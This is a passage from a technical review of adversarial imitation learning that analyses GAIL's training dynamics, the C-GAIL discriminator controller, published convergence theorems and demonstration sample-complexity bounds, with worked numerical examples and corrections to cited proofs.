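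These theorems do not carry over exactly to GAIL, because its policy learns from the discriminator's values and not from its gradient. The corresponding failure in GAIL is a flat reward when D is close to zero on everything the policy does. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the causes of poor training in adversarial imitation, along with a decision boundary that shifts whenever the policy does. Its example is a simulated humanoid trained with Adversarial Motion Priors, a method that learns from recorded movement without action labels. The humanoid learned the required walking style, but its performance fluctuated throughout training and had visibly deteriorated at 16 million samples.

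### Why the expert's policy may not be an equilibrium

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, apply the same kind of analysis to GAIL. They take the limit of infinitely small steps and let D and π take any value at each state-action pair. (In their notation D is the probability that a pair came from the learner, so D and 1 − D are swapped here.) The equations are

dD/dt = ρE/D − ρπ/(1 − D)

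dπ/dt = ρπ(s) · A(s,a)

where t is training time and ρπ(s) is how often the policy visits state s. The advantage A(s,a) is the long-run reward after taking action a in state s, minus the policy's average in that state. The reward is −log(1 − D) − λ log π. Its second term is an entropy bonus with weight λ, which pays the policy for being random.

The desired outcome is D = 1/2 everywhere and π = πE. At that point dD/dt is zero and GAIL's own reward is constant, but the entropy bonus still pushes the policy to change. Luo and colleagues conclude that this outcome is not an equilibrium and that GAIL cannot converge to it. They also prove that it becomes an equilibrium when λ = 0.

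The proof mistakenly leaves the immediate action's entropy reward out of the advantage, so in a problem with only one state it would give an advantage of zero. The conclusion still holds for most experts. In the two-action example, where the expert goes left 80 per cent of the time, an entropy weight of 0.1 gives going right an advantage of 0.11 and going left an advantage of −0.03, so the policy drifts towards going right. An exception is an expert that chooses all actions with equal probability, because every action then earns the same entropy bonus.

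Luo and colleagues present this result as an explanation of GAIL's instability, but it shows only that the equilibrium has moved. In the one-state example, the new equilibrium is where log(1 + πE/π) − λ log π is the same for both actions. For λ = 0.1, the policy there is about 76/24, and its reverse KL divergence from the expert is only 0.005 nats. Training can settle at this point without oscillating. The shift also follows from the objective Ho and Ermon state for GAIL, which is to minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus λ times the entropy.

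In practice, the entropy bonus often shifts the policy very little or not at all. Ho and Ermon used the bonus on only one of their nine tasks, with λ = 0.001, which would move an 80/20 policy to about 79.96/20.04. Luo and colleagues report strong oscillations in Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which trains its policy with TD3. TD3 normally has no entropy bonus, so something else must be causing those oscillations.

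### Without the entropy bonus, the oscillations die out

To make the analysis tractable, Luo and colleagues study a "one-step" version of GAIL in which a state occurs with a fixed probability c, whatever the policy does. Each state-action pair then has its own two equations. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, starts from these equations, sets λ to zero and removes one constant. With that constant included, the probability of every action would rise by the same amount at D = 1/2, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to one.

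Let E be the expert's probability of the action, and let u = D − 1/2 and w = π − E be small deviations from the desired outcome. Then

du/dt = −8cE·u − 2c·w

dw/dt = 2c·u

so the Jacobian is [[−8cE, −2c], [2c, 0]], with eigenvalues c(−4E ± 2√(4E² − 1)).

The entries −2c and 2c produce the rotation. If the policy takes an action too often, D falls, the reward falls and the policy takes the action less often. D is still too low when the policy reaches the expert's probability, so the policy overshoots. The entry −8cE is the damping that the Dirac-GAN lacks, and it arises because samples of the pair itself pull D back towards its correct value. Rare actions have few samples, so their damping is weak.

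| Expert's probability E | Eigenvalues (c = 1) | Deviation left after one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.70 and −5.70 | no oscillation |
| 0.5 | −2 (twice) | no oscillation |
| 0.2 | −0.80 ± 1.83i | 6% |
| 0.05 | −0.20 ± 1.99i | 53% |
| 0.01 | −0.04 ± 2.00i | 88% |

All the eigenvalues have negative real parts, so the system always converges locally. It oscillates as it converges when E is below 1/2, and rare actions take the longest to converge.

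Treating one action in isolation is exact when probability moves between two actions that the expert takes equally often. In other cases, the actions are linked because their probabilities must sum to one. The full system for the 80/20 expert has eigenvalues of −6.09c and (−0.95 ± 1.31i)c, so it also oscillates, but only about 1 per cent of the deviation remains after each cycle.

The entropy bonus also adds damping. It puts −cλ/E in the bottom right entry of the Jacobian, a term whose magnitude is largest for rare actions. With λ = 0.01, less than a fifth of the deviation remains after one cycle for an action with E = 0.01, compared with 88 per cent without the bonus. Removing the bonus would return the equilibrium to the expert's policy but make oscillations last longer.

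### What could keep the oscillations going

The idealised system converges, so lasting oscillations must come from factors it leaves out. The estimates below are based on adding one complication at a time to the same linear equations.

If the discriminator and policy update at the same time, small oscillations grow once the step size exceeds 2E/c, which is only 0.02/c for an action with E = 0.01. GAIL updates the discriminator first and then the policy, and in that order the oscillations shrink at step sizes up to about 1/c for rare actions. Moderately large steps alone are therefore unlikely to cause instability, although a policy that fully maximises each new reward can still swing between extremes.

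Delays are more dangerous. Suppose the discriminator learns from a replay buffer whose data have an average age of τ, with older data gradually fading out. For actions with E below 1/4, oscillations grow if

τ > 2E / (c(1 − 16E²))

This happens when the average age is about a third of a cycle for a 20 per cent action, but less than a hundredth of a cycle is enough for a 1 per cent action. The condition is the same if the buffer is up to date but the critic lags behind the discriminator by an average of τ. A method with both a buffer and a critic has two sources of delay.

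Sampling noise keeps restarting oscillations that would otherwise die out. Suppose both learners use a step size of 0.1 and each discriminator update uses 1,000 expert pairs and 1,000 policy pairs. An action's probability then fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.007, regardless of how common the action is. This is less than 1% of the probability for an action with probability 0.8, but about 70% for an action with probability 0.01. The estimate ignores noise in the policy updates, which would add to the fluctuations.

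Two other omissions are harder to quantify. First, the equations let D and π change at one pair without affecting any other, whereas a neural network shares its weights across all pairs. This sharing can remove the damping entirely, as in the Dirac-GAN, where a single weight sets the logit everywhere. Second, the one-step system ignores the effect of actions on later states. In real tasks, a discriminator error late in an episode changes the value of earlier actions, and each policy change alters which states the discriminator is trained on. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores finite steps, and their experiments do not separate any of these causes.

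### A controller for the discriminator

C-GAIL uses an idea from control theory to steer training, adding a correction to each of the one-step equations. The discriminator's correction, −k(D − 1/2), pulls D towards 1/2 with strength k. The policy's correction cancels the push from the entropy bonus at π = πE and adds a term of strength α that depends on π/πE. Luo and colleagues prove that these corrections make the expert's policy an asymptotically stable equilibrium under certain conditions on k, α and λ.

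Those conditions are stricter than necessary because of a sign error in the determinant of the Jacobian, where −4c² should be +4c². With the sign corrected, the system is stable even when k = 0 and α = 0, as long as the policy's correction still cancels the push from the entropy bonus. The theorem therefore depends mainly on the policy's correction, and the discriminator's correction only adds damping.

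The practical algorithm uses only the discriminator's correction, because the policy's correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which GAIL is trying to learn. The algorithm subtracts (k/2)(D − 1/2)², averaged over expert and policy pairs, from the discriminator's objective. Luo and colleagues say that this practical version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting.

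They state that this penalty produces the same dynamics as the correction in the theory, but the penalty is an average, and rare pairs contribute little to it. Near the equilibrium, it therefore adds damping of 2kcE instead of k, which raises total damping from 8cE to (8 + 2k)cE. With k = 1, damping increases by 25 per cent for every action, so rare actions are still the least damped.

The penalty also flattens the reward. A pair with a true density ratio of 4 gets an estimated ratio of about 3.1 with k = 1 and about 1.4 with k = 10. An entropy bonus, if there is one, then has more influence relative to the reward and moves the equilibrium further from the expert. In the example with λ = 0.1, the policy settles at about 76/24 without the penalty, 75/25 with k = 1, and 69/31 with k = 10. Used alone, the discriminator's correction therefore increases the displacement that the full controller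 was meant to remove.

A D close to 1/2 also does not show that the policy has matched the expert. In *KlaskTron-IL*, the discriminator was right only 55 to 60 per cent of the time, close to chance. Yet the policy commanded the maximum speed of 1 metre per second on 99.65 per cent of steps, while the trained expert never exceeded 0.2. An ideal discriminator could have separated the two almost perfectly by speed alone.

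Damping is nevertheless well supported for GANs. Mescheder and colleagues prove that penalising the discriminator's slope makes the Dirac-GAN converge locally. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) reaches the same result by pulling the generator towards a running average of its own past weights.

### How well C-GAIL works

Luo and colleagues first added the penalty to ordinary GAIL, using the code and test procedure from *imitation*, a library of standard implementations (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022). Episodes in these versions of the tasks never end early, so rewards for just surviving cannot explain the results.

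| Task | Expert | GAIL | C-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,408 ± 110 | 2,087 ± 187 | 2,411 ± 21 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,465 ± 162 | 3,293 ± 239 | 3,435 ± 50 |
| Hopper | 2,631 ± 19 | 2,579 ± 85 | 2,636 ± 8 |
| Swimmer | 298 ± 1 | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 |
| Walker2d | 2,631 ± 112 | 2,589 ± 121 | 2,633 ± 12 |

The clearest effect is on the spread, which is roughly five to ten times smaller on the four tasks other than Swimmer. The gains in average return are less certain. Assuming five seeds, as in Gleave and colleagues' procedure, only the difference on Ant is clearly larger than chance would explain. Gleave and colleagues' GAIL runs averaged 2,671 on Hopper and 2,643 on Walker2d, slightly above C-GAIL on both.

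Luo and colleagues call the ± figures standard deviations, but they may be 95 per cent confidence intervals, because most of the expert row is identical to a row in which Gleave and colleagues report such intervals. With five seeds, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the difference in spread would be large under either reading.

Luo and colleagues also added the penalty to Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which already had a gradient penalty on its discriminator. With four demonstrations and five seeds, the return rose from 3,268 ± 1,301 to 4,239 ± 43 on Ant and from 4,559 ± 303 to 5,913 ± 147 on Walker2d, but changed by less than 2 per cent on HalfCheetah and Hopper. With the added penalty, the algorithm reached 95 per cent of its maximum return on Hopper after 0.06 million updates, compared with 0.51 million without it. On Walker2d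 the figures were nearly the same, at 0.41 and 0.43 million. By the end of training, the Wasserstein distance between the policy's state distribution and the expert's was less than half as large with the added penalty as without it on all five tasks.

Those figures describe final performance, speed and variation between runs. Luo and colleagues assess oscillation within a run from plots of return during training, and estimate that the penalty reduced its range by a factor of about ten on Ant and more than three on Walker2d. They do not say how they measured the range. The curves also average five seeds, which hides some of the oscillation because returns from different seeds need not rise and fall together.

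A lower return can be the better result when the goal is to match an expert. Luo and colleagues added the penalty to DiffAIL, an adversarial method whose discriminator uses a diffusion model. The return fell from 5,143 to 4,207 on Ant and from 5,362 to 4,837 on HalfCheetah. The experts scored 4,228 and 4,463, so the penalty brought both policies closer to the behaviour they were meant to copy. On five Atari games with ten runs each, C-GAIL had the higher average on four and the smaller spread on all five. The Atari results should be treated with caution, because the table gives the expert an average of 21.32 at Pong, where the highest possible score is 21.

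Luo and colleagues tried k = 0.1, 1 and 10 with ordinary GAIL and reported that, at all three values, the policy generally reached the expert's return sooner and with less oscillation. This is hard to reconcile with the one-step theory. At k = 0.1, the penalty raises the damping near the equilibrium by only 2.5 per cent and lowers an estimated density ratio of 4 to about 3.9, so the improvement probably has another cause.

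## What has been proved about convergence

Unlike the eigenvalue test, several theorems follow a whole training run from its starting policy. Almost all of them study an objective of the form

min over π, max over r of { J(πE, r) − J(π, r) − ψ(r) }

Here J(π, r) is the expected return of π under the reward r, and the regulariser ψ penalises some candidate rewards more than others. GAIL's classification loss also has this form. If we substitute r = −log(1 − D) into the discriminator's objective, it becomes the expert's average reward minus the policy's average reward, minus

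ψ(r) = average of r − log(1 − exp(−r)) under ρE

A theorem about the general objective therefore covers GAIL only if this ψ meets its conditions.

### A stationary point, and one solved case

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyse the loop practitioners run, with one reward step and one policy step per round. Their result allows the policy to be a neural network with smooth gradients, but requires the reward to be a weighted sum of fixed features, with a quadratic penalty of strength μ on the weights. After about 1/ε rounds, with batches of about 1/ε samples, the squared gradients for both the policy and the reward have fallen below ε in at least one round. The policy must learn more slowly than the reward, with a step size at most μ/(30L + 5) times the reward's, where L measures how sharply the policy's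 objective curves.

A point with small gradients can still be far from the expert. In the two-action example, suppose a softmax policy goes left once in 10,000 steps. Its gradient is the product of the two action probabilities and the difference in reward, so it is about 0.0001 times that difference. The policy is nearly stationary, although the expert goes left 80 per cent of the time.

*On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2019) proves much more for a much simpler problem, the linear-quadratic regulator. The next state is a linear function of the state and action, the policy is a matrix that multiplies the state, and the cost is quadratic. From any starting policy that keeps the system stable, alternating gradient steps converge to the unique saddle point, where neither player can improve alone. The number of rounds needed to reach a tolerance ε is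 at first proportional to 1/ε, and eventually the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. This result applies to the last policy, not an average of the policies from all rounds.

The ratio of the two step sizes must stay between an upper and a lower limit. If the cost changes too fast, the policy may stop stabilising the system, and if it changes too slowly, the proof fails. Cai and colleagues argue that both limits can be met when the allowed costs are large, but they keep the diameter of the set of costs fixed. When the diameter is fixed, large costs differ little relative to their size, so the learner must know the expert's cost fairly well in advance.

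According to the abstract, the saddle point recovers the optimal policy and reward. The paper shows that the policy at the saddle point equals the expert's when ψ = 0, but the convergence proof requires a strongly convex ψ. When ψ is strongly convex and the saddle point's cost lies in the interior of the set of allowed costs, the policy matches the expert's only if ψ is smallest at a cost for which the expert is optimal.

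### Very wide networks

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) uses two-layer networks for the policy, reward and critic. Each round fits the critic, then takes one natural-gradient step on the policy and one gradient step on the reward. In the limit of wide networks, the policy step multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and η is the step size.

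This rule is a form of mirror descent, which tolerates a reward that keeps changing. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the classical guarantee. In any one state, over K rounds, the average value lost relative to any fixed policy is at most of order

Vmax/(1 − γ) · √(log A / K)

where A is the number of actions and Vmax is the largest value. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the values in every round. Averaging it over the states that the expert visits gives a bound on the gap in return. A similar bound holds for the reward player, and the sum of the two limits how far the learner can fall short of the expert.

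Zhang and colleagues obtain a worst-case gap of order 1/√T after T rounds, plus a bias from the regulariser, sampling error and network error. To keep the network error to order 1/√T, the width must grow as T⁶. For 100 rounds that is 10¹² neurons, ignoring constants, and the critic needs at least a proportional number of updates in every round. The weights of such a wide network barely move from their starting values, so it behaves almost like a weighted sum of fixed features.

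The proof also assumes that the density ratio ρE/ρπ has a root mean square of at most a constant C_h under every policy visited during training. A density chasm makes C_h large. By the Jensen bound used earlier for ratio estimation, C_h is at least 22,000 when the forward KL divergence is 20 nats. C_h multiplies the sampling error, which falls as one over the square root of the batch size, so the batch must be about 485 million times as large to compensate.

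### A global optimum in finite problems

Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, do not require wide networks and allow any environment with finitely many states and actions. Their reward has parameters α, and F(π, α) is the objective from the start of this section. They assume that F is strongly concave in α, meaning it curves downwards by at least μ in every direction and so has a single peak. Their algorithm runs for T rounds, each with three steps.

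1. Pick a random α.
2. Take K gradient steps that raise F, each with B new expert pairs and B new policy pairs.
3. Take one policy step against the resulting reward.

Let g(π) be the maximum of F(π, α) over α. Because F is strongly concave in α, the inner loop's squared distance from the maximising α shrinks like exp(−μ²K/(8L²)), where L now bounds the curvature in α, down to a noise level proportional to 1/B. The maximising α also changes smoothly with the policy, so the gradient of g equals the gradient of F with respect to the policy at that α. A policy step against a nearly optimal reward is therefore nearly a gradient step on g, which reduces the two-player problem to minimising g.

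However, g is not convex in the policy, and general min-max theory guarantees only a stationary point. Guan and colleagues go further by using a property of policy optimisation called gradient dominance. For a fixed reward,

F(π, α) − min over π′ of F(π′, α) ≤ C · max over π′ of ⟨π − π′, ∇F⟩

with C = 1/((1 − γ) · min ζ(s)), where ζ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. If no change of direction improves the policy, then no other policy is better. The reason is that a better policy must, in some state, choose actions with a higher long-run value. Shifting probability towards those actions also improves the current policy, provided that it visits that state. The starting probabilities ensure that it does.

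The same property holds for g. Let α be the worst-case reward for π, so that g(π) = F(π, α). For any other policy π′, g(π′) is at least F(π′, α), because g takes the worst case over all rewards. The gap between g(π) and the minimum of g is therefore no larger than the gap between F(π, α) and the minimum of F(·, α) over policies, which gradient dominance bounds. Every stationary point of g is therefore a global minimum.

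Guan and colleagues prove rates for several policy updates:

| Policy update | Error after T policy steps | Samples for error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | 1/((1 − γ)³√T) | 1/ε⁴ |
| Frank-Wolfe | 1/((1 − γ)³√T) | 1/ε⁴ |
| Trust region | 1/((1 − γ)²√T) | 1/ε³ |
| Trust region with entropy bonus | 1/((1 − γ)³T) | 1/ε² |
| Natural gradient | 1/((1 − γ)²√T) | 1/ε⁴ |

The table leaves out constants, logarithms, and the errors from a finite inner loop and finite batches. The projected method takes a gradient step and moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. Frank-Wolfe moves part of the way towards the policy that looks best under the current gradient. The trust-region method multiplies probabilities by exp(ηQ), as in mirror descent. The natural-gradient result also covers neural-network policies, but adds an error that more training does not remove. The size of this error depends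 on how well the network's gradients can represent the advantages.

To make ε ten times smaller, the trust-region method with an entropy bonus needs about 100 times as many samples, while the projected method needs 10,000 times as many. The bounds also depend heavily on γ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap in return can't exceed 100. Ignoring constants, the projected method needs 10⁸ policy steps before its bound falls below 100, and both trust-region methods need 10,000.

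### Does the optimum match the expert?

The theorem brings g close to its minimum, which is not quite the same as bringing the policy close to the expert. The expert has no gap with itself, so g(πE) = −min ψ. If π is within ε of the minimum of g, then for every reward r in the class

J(πE, r) − J(π, r) ≤ ψ(r) − min ψ + ε

Guan and colleagues use a simpler bound. If the regulariser ψ is never negative and the reward class contains the true reward, the imitation gap is at most max ψ + ε.

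Whether the regulariser moves the optimum depends on where ψ is smallest. In the two-action example, let the reward be one number per action, and let ψ be μ/2 times the squared distance between that reward and a reference reward. If the reference is zero for both actions, then g is the squared distance between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, divided by 2μ, and its minimum is at the expert's 80/20. If the reference is 1 for going right and 0 for going left, the minimum with μ = 0.1 is at 75/25. In general, the expert is a global minimum whenever ψ is smallest at a constant reward, because a constant reward gives every policy the same return. GAIL's ψ meets this condition because it is smallest when D = 1/2 everywhere, which makes the reward constant.

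Luo and colleagues' proof that GAIL cannot converge to the expert does not contradict this, because the proof depends on an entropy bonus, which moves the optimum. A bonus with weight λ can increase the bound on the imitation gap by as much as λ · log A/(1 − γ). The trust-region method with an entropy bonus has the fastest rate in the table, but it converges to the moved optimum instead of the expert.

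A regulariser makes a given ε less informative even when it does not move the optimum. With the zero reference, μ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the policy can be as far from the optimum as 70/30. Reducing μ to 0.01 improves the worst case to 79/21, but for small μ the projected method's step size shrinks in proportion to μ, so training takes longer.

### Averages can hide a cycle

*Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) considers finite problems in which the discriminator assigns each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1. After each episode, the policy takes one mirror-descent step. The cost of each pair then rises if the learner visits it more often than the expert does in the demonstrations, and falls otherwise. This approach needs neither an inner loop nor strong concavity, and an exploration bonus replaces the assumption that the learner already reaches the expert's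 states.

Shani and colleagues bound the same kind of regret as Chen, Giammarino and colleagues' off-policy analysis, which uses a single worst-case cost function for all K episodes. They split this regret into the policy's regret, the cost player's regret and an error from limited demonstrations. The first two parts grow as √K, so the average regret per episode falls as 1/√K until it reaches a floor set by the demonstrations.

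Because the cost function is the same for all episodes, gaps in opposite directions can cancel. In the earlier replay-buffer example, the policy switches forever between always choosing left and always choosing right, but its average approaches the expert's 80/20 split, so the regret stays bounded. A regret bound of order √K therefore does not rule out permanent oscillation. Zhang and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation, because it applies to a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random before each episode.

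The nested loop gives a stronger guarantee. Guan and colleagues take the worst-case reward in each round before averaging, so gaps in different rounds cannot cancel. If the average error is ε, at most a tenth of the rounds can have an error above 10ε, but the final policy could come from one of those rounds.

Recent results for simpler games do apply to the strategies played in the last round. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) considers two players with a fixed d × d table of payoffs. It proves that, with high probability, every pair of strategies played after roughly d/ε² rounds is within ε of equilibrium. The algorithm builds these strategies by averaging auxiliary ones. Averaging is easy with tables of probabilities, but averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their behaviour.

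*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) studies a related adversarial problem, training a model of the environment against a critic. A KL penalty makes the saddle point unique, which rules out instability caused by multiple equilibria. But uniqueness alone does not stop training from rotating around the saddle point, as happens in the Dirac-GAN. For adversarial imitation itself, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) bounds how much data a learner needs but does not bound the training dynamics.

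### How the assumptions compare with practice

| Theorem | Problem | Reward steps per policy step | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | smooth policies, fixed reward features | 1 | gradients in the best round |
| Cai and colleagues | linear system, quadratic cost | 1 | the last policy |
| Zhang and colleagues | finite actions, extremely wide networks | 1 | a mixture of all policies |
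| Guan and colleagues | finite states and actions, strongly concave objective | K | the average worst-case error |
| Shani and colleagues | finite states and actions, table of costs | 1 | the average gap under any one cost |

For a weighted sum of fixed features, a quadratic penalty on the weights is enough to ensure strong concavity. The loss of an ordinary neural discriminator is not concave in its weights. Even with a separate logit for every state-action pair, the curvature of the classification loss is (ρE + ρπ) · D(1 − D), which almost vanishes when the discriminator is confident. The factor D(1 − D) falls from 0.25 at a logit of 0 to 0.000045 at a logit of 10. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which also estimates density ratios with a discriminator, relies on a similar constant, which is 0.0008 for ratios between 0.1 and 10 and about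 0.000001 for ratios between 0.01 and 100.

The number of inner steps in Guan and colleagues' bound grows with the square of L/μ. With logits between −10 and 10, this gives more than 200 million reward steps per policy step, even if expert and policy together visit all pairs equally often, whereas practitioners take one or a few. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared 1 and 10 reward steps on Acrobot, MountainCar and Hopper and found similar performance, which suggests that the long inner loop matters more for the proof than for training. But this comparison used fixed reward features. Training the whole reward network gave slightly higher returns but was less stable and took longer to converge.

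That result comes from only three tasks with five runs each, but it suggests that the theorems leave out a real source of instability by fixing the features. Fixing the features may not reduce performance much. On simulated robots with 10 demonstrations, Shani and colleagues found that linear cost functions did almost as well as neural ones, and both did better than GAIL.

The assumption about starting states is restrictive because the constant C contains one over the smallest starting probability. The published rates for the projected and Frank-Wolfe methods leave out this factor. A simulated robot usually starts every episode in nearly the same pose, so most states have a starting probability of zero and the bound is infinite. The trust-region method also requires the ability to reset the environment to any state, because it estimates the value of every state-action pair from trial runs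 that start at that pair.

Ergodicity is a much milder assumption. It requires the influence of the starting state to fade at a geometric rate, which Guan and colleagues' sampling scheme guarantees by restarting the environment with probability 1 − γ at each step. At γ = 0.99, however, the influence fades slowly, which adds further factors of 1/(1 − γ) that the published rates do not include.

The inner loop also draws new expert pairs at every step, while in practice a discriminator is trained on the same few demonstrations thousands of times. The theorem therefore cannot explain failures caused by memorising them. It also does not cover data from old policies, for which the off-policy analysis discussed earlier needs separate conditions. It bounds the expected error, so it does not explain why some random seeds succeed and others fail. Apart from the linear-quadratic case, the global results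 all assume a finite set of actions, so they do not apply to a nearly deterministic robot controller with continuous actions, where rotation like that of the Dirac-GAN is most likely.

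## How many demonstrations and interactions are needed

Even a training loop that converges can settle on a poor policy if it has too little data. Expert sample complexity is the number of demonstrations a learner needs to bring the imitation gap below ε, and interaction complexity is the number of episodes it needs in the environment. Most theoretical work considers episodes with a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. Papers scale rewards differently, but here the rewards in an episode add up to between 0 and 1 unless the text gives another scale, so ε = 0.1 means a tenth of the largest possible return.

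### How the errors add up

Errors in imitation can come from having too few demonstrations, knowing too little about the environment's dynamics, or stopping optimisation too early. To see how these errors combine, suppose the learner estimates the expert's return from the demonstrations with an error of at most e_demo for every reward r in some class, and estimates any policy's return from its own experience with an error of at most e_dyn. It then looks for the policy that minimises the largest estimated gap between the expert's return and the policy's over all rewards in the class, and gets within e_opt of the minimum.

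The expert's own policy has a true gap of zero, so its estimated gap is at most e_demo + e_dyn. The chosen policy's estimated gap is therefore at most e_demo + e_dyn + e_opt. Converting that estimate back into a true gap adds the two estimation errors again:

J(πE, r) − J(π, r) ≤ 2·e_demo + 2·e_dyn + e_opt

This holds for every reward in the class, as long as the learner can represent the expert's policy. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) use this kind of argument in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*.

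For a single reward, N demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's return to within √(log(2/δ)/(2N)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For M rewards at once, log(2/δ) becomes log(2M/δ). With 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the error is 0.04 for one reward and 0.09 for a million. Many bounds on the number of demonstrations therefore have the form log|R|/ε², where |R| is the number of rewards in the class and ε is the error. For an infinite class, |R| is replaced by the covering number, which is the number of rewards needed to approximate every reward in the class.

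### These bounds do not involve a density ratio

The largest value of J(πE, r) − J(π, r) over a class of rewards is an integral probability metric, which measures the difference between two distributions as the largest gap in average value over a class of functions. It stays finite even when the density ratio is infinite. If the policy in the two-action example always goes left, the density ratio for going right is infinite, but the gap is at most 0.2 for any reward between 0 and 1. The density chasm also doesn't affect estimates of average rewards.

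For the same reason, most of these theorems do not apply to GAIL or other ratio-based algorithms. They assume bounded rewards and a reward learner that directly maximises the gap in return. GAIL's discriminator minimises a classification loss, and its reward has no upper limit.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020) prove in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* that if one of several common f-divergences between the occupancy measures is at most ε, the imitation gap is at most of order √ε/(1 − γ). A ratio-based method that reached a small divergence would therefore also have a small gap. But the divergence is hard to check from samples. In a continuous space, two finite samples almost never share a point, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is log 2, its maximum, even when the policy is perfect.

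Xu, Li and Yu therefore analyse an integral probability metric defined by the discriminator networks. A simpler class of networks makes the sample estimate more reliable, but one that is too simple can miss differences that affect the true reward.

### Linear and quadratic growth with the horizon

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, the expert earns 1 point per step, and one wrong action forfeits all later points. A cloned policy that makes a mistake on one step in 10,000 loses about 48 points on average. If the task has 2,000 steps, the same policy loses about 187, nearly four times as many, because it has more chances to make a mistake and each mistake forfeits more points on average.

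Xu, Li and Yu prove this pattern for discounted problems, in which 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon. If the cloned policy's KL divergence from the expert, averaged over the expert's states, is at most ε, its imitation gap is at most 2√2·R√ε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward per step. They give an example in which the quadratic growth is unavoidable. Their bound for GAIL contains only one factor of 1/(1 − γ).

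The two bounds use different divergences, so they do not by themselves show that GAIL needs fewer demonstrations. In the 1,000-step task, the cloned policy's divergence from the expert is only 0.0001 when measured on actions in the expert's states, but its occupancy measure differs from the expert's by 0.048 in total variation. Multiplying 0.048 by 1,000 gives the same loss of 48 points. The bound for matching occupancy measures is better partly because that target is harder to reach. Xu, Li and Yu warn that the result does not make GAIL better overall.

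A direct count of demonstrations gives a fairer comparison. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, study problems with |S| states and rewards of up to 1 per step. They prove that a learner that copies the expert wherever it can has an expected gap of at most about |S|H² log(N)/N, even if the expert acts randomly.

If the expert is deterministic, one visit to a state reveals the expert's action there, so this rate comes from states that no demonstration has visited. If the expert visits a state with probability p at a given step, the chance that N demonstrations all miss it and a later episode reaches it is p(1 − p)^N, which is at most about 1/(2.7N). Each mistake can lose up to H points, so summing over |S| states and H steps gives a bound of about |S|H²/(2.7N).

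No method that learns only from stored demonstrations can avoid the factor H² in the worst case, but a learner that knows the dynamics can do better. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm, Mimic-MD, has a gap of about |S|H^(3/2)/N. Where the demonstrations have revealed the expert's actions, it calculates how often the expert visits each state, and it estimates only the rest from samples. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) showed in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that Mimic-MD runs efficiently and that the exponent 3/2 cannot be improved.

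### When one demonstration is enough

These results do not explain how adversarial methods can match an expert on a 1,000-step robot task from a single demonstration. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) attributes this success to a task structure in which a wrong action leads to a bad state that the learner cannot leave.

For example, suppose there are ten safe states and one bad state. In a safe state, the expert's action earns 1 point and leads to a random safe state, while the only other action earns nothing and leads to the bad state forever. The correct action can differ between states and steps. The learner has one demonstration of 1,000 steps, which shows the correct action in only one of the ten safe states at each step.

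A cloned policy has to guess in the other nine states, so it chooses correctly with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 at each step. On average, it earns about 1.2 of a possible 1,000 points.

A learner that knows the dynamics can try to match the demonstration's state visits at every step. In a state the demonstration missed, a wrong action does not increase the mismatch at that step, but it makes the learner less likely to be in the demonstrated states later. To minimize the total mismatch, the learner must therefore take the correct action in every state before the last step. At the last step there are no later visits to guide the choice, and guessing loses 0.45 points on average. The learner still performs almost perfectly, even though one demonstration is a very poor estimate of where the expert goes, with a total variation distance of 0.9 from the expert's true state distribution at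 every step.

Xu, Li and colleagues prove a general version for TV-AIL, which minimises total variation distance. With rewards of up to 1 per step, its gap is at most of order min{1, √(|S|/N)}, regardless of the task's length. They modelled the structure on walking robots and Atari games, where a mistake can end the episode.

On those same tasks, much of GAIL's success comes from its reward for staying in the episode. A constant reward for avoiding the bad state would solve the ten-state example just as well, so success on such a task does not show that the learner learned much from the demonstration. The theory also does not explain some successes. Four demonstrations were enough for FAIRL to far outperform cloning on HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early.

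Without this structure, matching visits can be worse than cloning. Suppose each episode starts in one of two equally likely states and stays there, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Of 20 demonstrations, 9 start in the first state and 11 in the second. Cloning copies the expert perfectly. The matching learner spends 50 per cent of its time in the first state, compared with 45 per cent in the demonstrations. The total mismatch is the same whether the learner takes the expert's action or another one during the extra 5 per cent. The learner can therefore act wrongly a tenth of the time in that state and lose up to 5 per cent of the return.

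Sampling fluctuations of this kind shrink as 1/√N. Xu, Li and colleagues prove that TV-AIL's gap can be as large as order H√(|S|/N) on problems where the state never changes.

### When cloning catches up

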